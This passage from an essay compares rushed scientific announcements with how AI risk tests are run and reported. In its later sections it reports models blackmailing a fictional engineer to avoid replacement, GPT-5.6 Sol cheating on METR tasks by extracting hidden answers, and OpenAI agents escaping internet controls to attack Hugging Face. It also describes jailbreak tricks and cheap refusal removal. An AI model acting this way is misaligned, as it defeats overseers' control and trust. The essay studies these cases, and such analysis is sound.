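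Other scientists soon pointed out that such short matches are common. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. If all were equally likely, a database of 10 billion amino acids would contain any particular one about 150 times by chance. Two of the insertions were only six amino acids long, and the two longer ones matched HIV only with gaps. A related bat coronavirus also had three of the four insertions, so those three were not unique to the new virus.

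The mistake was much like Picciano's. The researchers had found something that looked rare but had not checked how often it turns up elsewhere. This time the correction was fast because anyone could repeat the search on a computer. They withdrew the paper on 2 February, two days after posting it.

The claim that the coronavirus contained HIV sequences persisted after the fast correction. In April Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, repeated it on French television.

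The most useful early result came from RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments that the University of Oxford led in British hospitals. Its researchers randomly assigned patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, or to usual care alone. On 16 June 2020 they announced in a press release that the drug had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. British health officials recommended it the same day. The researchers posted a preprint six days later, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a reviewed report on 17 July. The table gives the journal's figures for deaths within 28 days.

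| Patients at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| No oxygen | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

The ratios in the press release had been 0.65 and 0.80, so review changed them very little. Some doctors still objected to the announcement. The surgeon Atul Gawande called it unacceptable to promote results by press release without the paper. His complaint was reasonable, because for six days doctors could not examine the details, including the possible harm to patients who did not need oxygen.

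But a month's delay would also have done harm. Águas, Mahdi and colleagues (2021), in *Potential Health and Economic Impacts of Dexamethasone Treatment for Patients with COVID-19*, estimated that the drug could save about 650,000 lives worldwide between July and December 2020. That is more than 100,000 a month, although their range for the whole period was 240,000 to 1.4 million.

RECOVERY fits OMB's example of an urgent finding almost exactly. Ethics reviewers and the British drug regulator had approved the trial before it began, and it had concurrent controls and thousands of patients. The press release was as hasty as the EPA's announcement of 17 May 1980, but the trial's design could support the claim.

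Formal review before publication did not guarantee reliable findings either. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a reviewed paper that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, apparently using records of 96,000 patients. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. Outside scientists then questioned the records, and the company that had supplied them refused to let auditors see them. Three of the authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, compared with two days for the preprint about HIV.

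### How much preprints change

*Tracking Changes between Preprint Posting and Journal Publication during a Pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared preprints from the first months of 2020 with the versions that journals later published. The conclusions in the abstract changed in some definite way for 17.2 per cent of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2 per cent of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the main message.

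In *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles*, Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022) compared the preprint and journal versions of 547 clinical studies. The two versions agreed on the interpretation in 96.2 per cent of cases, but among the 535 pairs that gave a figure for the main outcome, the figures matched in only 81.1 per cent.

These rates overstate the reliability of preprints as a group, because both studies could count only those that journals had accepted. The preprint about HIV would not have been counted. Of the preprints posted in the month that Janda and colleagues studied, 23 per cent remained unpublished two years later, and some of those were probably the weakest. Agreement also does not prove that a result is right, since reviewers can miss the authors' errors.

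### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often leave out caveats because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people saw a figure either alone or with its uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. The fall came mostly from describing the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

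That finding is only partly reassuring for a case like Love Canal, because the EPA had no range to give and would have had to tell people in words that the evidence was poor. In experiments during the pandemic, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues told readers the quality of the evidence that eye protection reduces infection. Those told it was low trusted the information less. An honest agency should accept this, because a weak study deserves less trust.

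Leaving uncertainty out of an announcement can damage trust more if conflicting information appears later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties during a Pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Half read a confident version and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the confident version, by 0.34 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). The difference in willingness to be vaccinated was the same size.

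An effect of 0.34 is modest. In a random pair with one person from each group, the reader of the confident version would have lost more trust about 60 per cent of the time. But the participants read an imaginary announcement on a screen, while the residents of Love Canal heard conflicting statements about their own health.

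## AI and biological weapons: early tests without controls and later trials

Like Picciano's study, the first tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon had no control group. They tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to generate text from vast amounts of writing, including scientific papers. In 2023 researchers in Massachusetts saw people get alarming answers from chatbots, but did not check how much similar people could find with an ordinary search engine. Researchers call an experiment that makes this comparison an uplift study, because it measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The first such studies with random assignment appeared in 2024, and a large laboratory trial followed in 2026.

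### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nine to twelve people without scientific training split into three groups and spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them the names of four worrying viruses and an outline of how someone might obtain them. Two groups used known tricks to get round occasional refusals, and the third group met no refusals.

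The paper's abstract claimed that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists had credibly identified such agents. Nobody in the exercise had tried any laboratory work. According to the paper, three of the four viruses were not especially likely to cause a pandemic if released. The fourth, smallpox, certainly would, but the paper described it as out of reach for nonscientists.

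Soice and colleagues were more candid than Picciano about their method. They called it a "qualitative classroom exercise" and wrote that they had kept no detailed records and had not registered a plan in advance. But these disclosures came in the methods section at the end, and the abstract did not mention that there was no comparison group. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. Adding three groups that used only search engines would have taken little more than another hour of class time.

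They published because they found the results concerning enough to justify a warning. They also thought the risk of publishing was tolerable, since the viruses people might be able to obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic.

### Models without safeguards

Some of the same researchers ran a second test that included a comparison. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, studied Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can retrain the model. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours asking how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They put openly malicious questions to the ordinary model and to a version that other developers had retrained not to refuse.

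The ordinary model nearly always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. This is good evidence about safeguards. Training a model like Llama 2 cost millions of dollars, but removing its refusals cost about $200. However, the test only compared two versions of an AI model, so it could not show whether either was more useful than the internet.

None of the 17 obtained all the information they needed, though one came very close. The researchers then got every missing piece from the altered model themselves in less than an hour. They already knew what to ask and which answers were wrong, so this tested the model's knowledge, not what a beginner could do with it.

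Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that people could have found the information elsewhere. They replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that chatbots make information quicker to find and easier to understand. The reply is plausible, but they could have tested it by measuring how far a group with only internet access got in the same three hours.

Both papers appeared while governments were deciding how to regulate AI. The first recommended that outside experts test new models before the public could use them. The second proposed making developers who release weights liable for any catastrophe that follows, whoever causes it. Some European governments wanted to exempt open models from liability at the time. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies with the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological weapons.

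The classroom exercise was at most one of many influences on that order, but other researchers soon cited it regularly. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) listed it among the discussions and concerns that motivated *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, their study for the American research institute RAND.

Researchers also began citing one early warning in support of another. Gopal and colleagues wrote that their results echoed recent work on planning attacks with chatbots, and cited RAND's preliminary report. In its summary of that report, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND claimed only that AI could generate "concerning text" and left the practical effect to later research. RAND's final results, published in January 2024, showed no effect.

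### The first controlled studies

RAND's researchers formed 12 teams of three to play attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily have been chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the individual scores RAND published, runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have been worth knowing about, but it would still have left the average plan at about 4.3, and on RAND's scale a plan that scores 4 has multiple flaws.

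The make-up of the teams seems to have mattered more than AI. RAND added three teams outside the random assignment, and the one made up of experts in getting round chatbots' safeguards scored highest. Its score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But Mouton and colleagues attributed the success mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. Fewer judges had scored its plan, which also had not gone through a round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

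One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions. The study tested mid-2023 models with their safeguards on, so it showed little about what people could do with a model like the one Gopal and colleagues had used.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dealt with this in its own study the same month. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) criticised earlier tests for leaving open whether AI was any better than the internet. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Outside graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

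| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, though the company noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had measured nothing else. It is also unclear whether the biologists gained more because they asked better questions or because their model did not refuse to answer. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

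OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", and RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. The data differ less than these descriptions suggest, because both studies were too small to rule out a modest gain. Both also tested only planning and information, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

### Precautions without proof

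The developers became more worried in 2025. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, ran its own uplift trials on two generations of its Claude models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which helped persuade the company to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues also criticised earlier uplift studies for using as few as 8 to 10 people. A control group is of limited use in a study that small. If four of five people succeeded with a model and one of five succeeded without it, the p-value would be about 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

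In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors to o3, then the company's leading model, to reach its "high" level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. By the end of the year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all tightened their precautions. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that the companies could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background.

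"We cannot rule it out" is a much more careful claim than the EPA's statement that residents were at greater risk, because it describes what the companies did not know. Blocking certain answers is also far easier to reverse than moving 700 families. But no small trial can rule out uplift, so a company that uses this standard could keep its restrictions indefinitely, whatever the evidence. The restrictions also withhold knowledge that is useful for making vaccines and drugs.

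### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helped beginners with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

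The trial had the protections that the Biogenics study lacked. The researchers registered their main measure of success before starting, and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the people who judged them did not know which group each sample came from. This was important because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board.

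The main measure was whether a person completed all three of the core tasks. The table compares the results with two predictions.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters predicted too many successes for both groups, about 21 with AI and 9 without. They overestimated how much AI would help and underestimated how hard the work was for anyone. Without the control group, a reader might have blamed the low success rate entirely on the AI models.

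The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to reveal much about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. Nobody is likely to run a trial that large, because each person would need 156 hours of laboratory time.

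Other measures slightly favoured AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps were not independent. Only people who had completed one step could complete the next.

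The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 would manage it with AI, but the number could be anywhere from 15 to 52. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86 per cent.

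Unexpectedly, participants who used AI came to find it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source. The opinions of people who had never used AI for the work were evidently a poor substitute for comparing the two groups.

### Better results on a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a very different result the same month. They gave 57 people with no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult problems that could be solved on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

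The two studies used many of the same models, so newer AI cannot explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This probably explains much of the gap, since a chatbot can often answer a written question directly, but a person still has to handle the cells. The participants also differed, as most in the study by Zhang and colleagues could program.

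Zhang and colleagues also reported that beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. This comparison is weaker because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the beginners had what the researchers called ample time. The study also found that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, which is more worrying for anyone relying on safeguards.

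### Why old models cannot clear new ones

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Active Site finished the trial in August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. The CDC's retest at Love Canal also had a timing problem, because chromosome damage could have faded before the CDC looked for it.

How much this matters depends on why AI helped so little. Better models could remove the obstacle if it was bad advice, but might change little if it was the participants' lack of practical skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". For one core task, they frequently recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to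 order the right ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later reviewed the participants' conversations for RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. They found that incorrect advice had been common and that models from 2026 gave better answers. This is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result, but more accurate advice does not guarantee that more beginners would succeed, because they would still have to ask the right questions and carry out the work.

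The need for practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assumed. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few in either group completed all the core tasks, and they did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies.

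Newer systems may also need less from the user. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than people using them, so some participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers. RAND has since been studying AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, because they might let people without training operate specialised biological software. A trial of beginners typing questions into a chatbot would not test whether agents can do this.

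### Whether the early warnings were right

In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies warned again about the risk of biological weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that a chatbot gave David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, unrequested suggestions for an attack that he found "chilling". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

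This was almost the same exchange as in 2023. An expert like Relman has a kind of comparison, because he knows the scientific literature and can tell when an answer goes beyond what most people would find. But that comparison depends on his experience, as did Picciano's estimate that 1 person in 100 had a long fragment. An expert can judge whether an answer is correct and dangerous much better than he can judge whether a beginner could have found it elsewhere or used it.

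The companies' reply is also incomplete. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says that getting all the information in one answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". On the computer tasks, both groups had the internet and the group with AI did far better, which supports his argument. Gopal and colleagues made the same argument in 2023 but didn't have the evidence to support it.

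Their main warning was about future models, and it may yet prove correct. But they gave no date, so no trial of existing models could have proved them wrong. If a later model does let beginners make a dangerous virus, that will not show that their 17 participants provided good evidence for the warning. Similarly, later research supported the suspicion behind Picciano's benzene study but not his method.

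OpenAI argued in 2024 that researchers should also reconsider what counts as a positive result. The usual statistical tests limit false alarms to about 5 per cent, but missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. The laboratory trial had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling of the odds. Accepting weaker evidence would catch more real dangers, but it would also lead to more restrictions on biologists that bring no benefit. Researchers would still need a comparison, because without one they cannot estimate how often they are making either mistake.

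Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, but money for more testing is available. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

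A repeat of the Active Site trial could save money by giving every new participant access to AI and using the 76 people who had only the internet in 2025 as historical controls. If more of the new group succeeded, the cause might be better AI models, but it might also be better videos, clearer instructions or more capable recruits.

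## How preliminary AI test results are published in 2025 and 2026

In most tests of AI models, a tester gives the model tasks or an invented situation, runs it many times, and has a person or program score the output. This requires no volunteers or laboratory and takes days or weeks, so developers often publish results on the day they release a model, usually without peer review. The warnings attached to these results tend to be much longer than Picciano's single sentence, but they help only if readers see them and somebody outside the company can check the result.

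### METR's corrected time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, and several people review any run that looks like cheating.

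METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and runs each one several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time an expert needs for it, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software had penalised high values of β, which made the curves too flat and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, which would reduce a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours. In a post on 20 March, METR (2026) explained the mistake and tested how other choices would have changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that then had the longest horizon.

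| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Pretending that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5.3 hours |

Counterintuitively, giving the model credit for easy tasks it had failed shortened its horizon, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and METR had no task longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end. The 12-hour figure is therefore rough. METR's published confidence intervals already allowed for this, often running from half the estimate to double it, and the March correction was small by comparison. In January, one of the method's main authors had warned in a METR post (2026) that many people overstated the precision of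 the measurements.

The task lengths have a weakness similar to that of Picciano's estimate of the background rate. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its analysis in March suggested that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR put its data and code online, so anyone can refit the curve, but it keeps most of the tasks private.

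### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In many runs, the model had exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods, which METR called cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The test produced three very different results, depending on how METR counted those runs.

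| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

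This is a good way to publish a result that depends on an unsettled question. The EPA could have done the same in 1980 by giving the odds of finding Picciano's eight cases at several possible background rates. Residents would then have known that the background rate was the missing information.

METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures and partly on the assumption that this model would resemble earlier ones.

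The press kept the main caveat. Transformer ran the headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and eWeek ran *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). But The Decoder lost a qualification when its headline, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, went on to claim that the model cheats more than any before it. METR had compared it only with public models it had tested in one set-up, and had warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The main caveat probably survived because it was also the best story, whereas a wide confidence interval on its own would have been much easier to leave out.

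METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said they were meant to check only for confidential information, and that their review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. The disclosure was candid, but it cannot reassure readers about other tests, because they would never see a report that a company had blocked.

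### The blackmail tests

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on how it had tested the model. In one test the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model learned from emails that a newer system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the new system as sharing the model's values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

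On the same page, Anthropic wrote that it had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical methods such as pleading by email. The test was part of a wider assessment that Anthropic called a "first-time pilot assessment", and the company did not think the behaviour it had found amounted to a major new risk.

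Anthropic later wrote that this detail had received widespread attention. Fortune (2025) reported the blackmail but also said that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and that the model had only two real options. A year later the website Parameter wrote that the model had used blackmail "against its own engineering team", although the engineer was fictional. The first reporters had read the system card, but later writers could work from earlier news stories, and each new summary could leave out the word "fictional".

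The following month Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several companies, with 100 runs of each model in each situation. The table gives the share of runs in which each of three models attempted blackmail.

| Situation | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, and goals that conflict with the company's | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | 66% | 0% |
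| Neither (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control condition is strong evidence that the threat and the conflict produced the blackmail, and that access to a compromising email was not enough. But the percentages do not show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave, and it knew of no such case outside a test. Picciano's results had the same limit because Paigen had chosen residents from the most exposed streets.

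A further experiment shows how much the blackmail rate depended on the prompt. Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. In 65 per cent of 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in 6.5 per cent of those. In the 21 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, it attempted blackmail 55 per cent of the time. Anthropic gave no figure for the remaining runs, but the overall rate must lie between 16 and 30 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent without the notice.

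Anthropic also reported that the model blackmailed more often when it took the scenario to be real, so contrived tests might understate the problem. Anthropic added that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that the company could not be sure of either interpretation.

The research led to changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Claude 4 as the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed live during training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) states that by that summer the company had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

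Lynch and colleagues were more careful about numbers in that follow-up. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and warned that this was enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, a rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 74 per cent. They also warned that they had searched for failures and had used some models more than others in that search, so a low rate might only mean that they had not found the right scenario.

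### Lessons from research on apes

In July 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised research of this kind on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its makers do not want. It compared this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had reported striking successes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, without counting how often the signs made no sense. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising it.

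Summerfield and colleagues complained that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked controls, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human intentions. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and used it on the model's behalf. A study of chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model might just have played badly.

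They also cited the blackmail test as an example, arguing that it revealed little about what the model would do in a less contrived situation because the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic's control condition addresses their general complaint about missing controls, but not this one. A better test would add ordinary alternatives one at a time and measure how quickly the blackmail disappears.

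As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet been formally peer reviewed. They accepted that early release is sometimes justified when models improve every few months, because adding every possible control could delay a study until it no longer mattered. But they thought researchers had favoured speed too much.

Summerfield and colleagues rejected the argument that, since scheming could be catastrophic, weaker evidence for it should be enough. They held that judging evidence by how much is at stake encourages bias. They are right about the evidence, but a government can act on a weak result while admitting that it is weak. Barbara Blum of the EPA did roughly this when she announced the relocation in 1980.

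### Standards for reporting

Medical researchers have long used checklists of what a report on a trial must contain. In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 items include:

- how well human graders agree with one another
- how people perform on the same test
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion
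- how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release

Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had also co-written STREAM, then checked three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on 23 criteria and found 7 that none of them met, even partly. No report gave a sample question, for example, or described precisely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The three companies were among the most open in the industry, and they had published these reports before STREAM existed.

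A missing detail about how a test was run can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on a test of practical virology, the same as an older model, o1. It had used an easier form of the test, in which only one answer is correct. When the test's makers used the harder form that they later recommended, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

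STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so Picciano would have earned some credit for admitting that he had no contemporary controls, even though his study would have been just as weak. STREAM's first version also excludes uplift studies and open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so it would not have covered the blackmail test.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes broader reporting. Developers would state when they ran each test, when they released the results and who saw them first. They would also disclose tests of earlier versions and explain how they guard against publishing only favorable results. These disclosures would be particularly useful when a model changes between testing and release, as Claude Opus 4 did.

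### The Hugging Face disclosures and outside access

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

News of the attack came out earlier, but its full scale became public only on 26 August. That day OpenAI published its findings and a statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and outside investigators released METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). People had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found that about 700 had attacked. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI had already revealed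 some important facts in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, after the investigators began their work.

At Love Canal, the EPA announced an alarming figure before anyone reviewed it, whereas in this case the public had a figure that was far too low during the review. It took time to work out why the agents behaved as they did, and three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. A rough count of the agents would have needed less interpretation, so OpenAI could perhaps have released one earlier with a warning that it might change.

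METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful, but it depends on how much OpenAI let the investigators see. According to its headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

Outside testers usually get much less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access to give, and that testers can often only send a model questions and read its answers. Testers rarely get a new model more than a few weeks before its launch. Researchers who probe models without permission may lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

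Developers' own policies leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at the time at 90 per cent for promising to share results but 50 per cent for replication, because the policy did not require outsiders to repeat the tests.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Both sides would agree on access before the review begins, so the developer could not restrict it once the findings looked bad. A similar agreement with Picciano would have spared the HHS panel a wasted flight to Houston. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face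 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

Even an evaluator with access has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the developer for its next contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore considers how to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them.

### How far the comparison with 1980 holds

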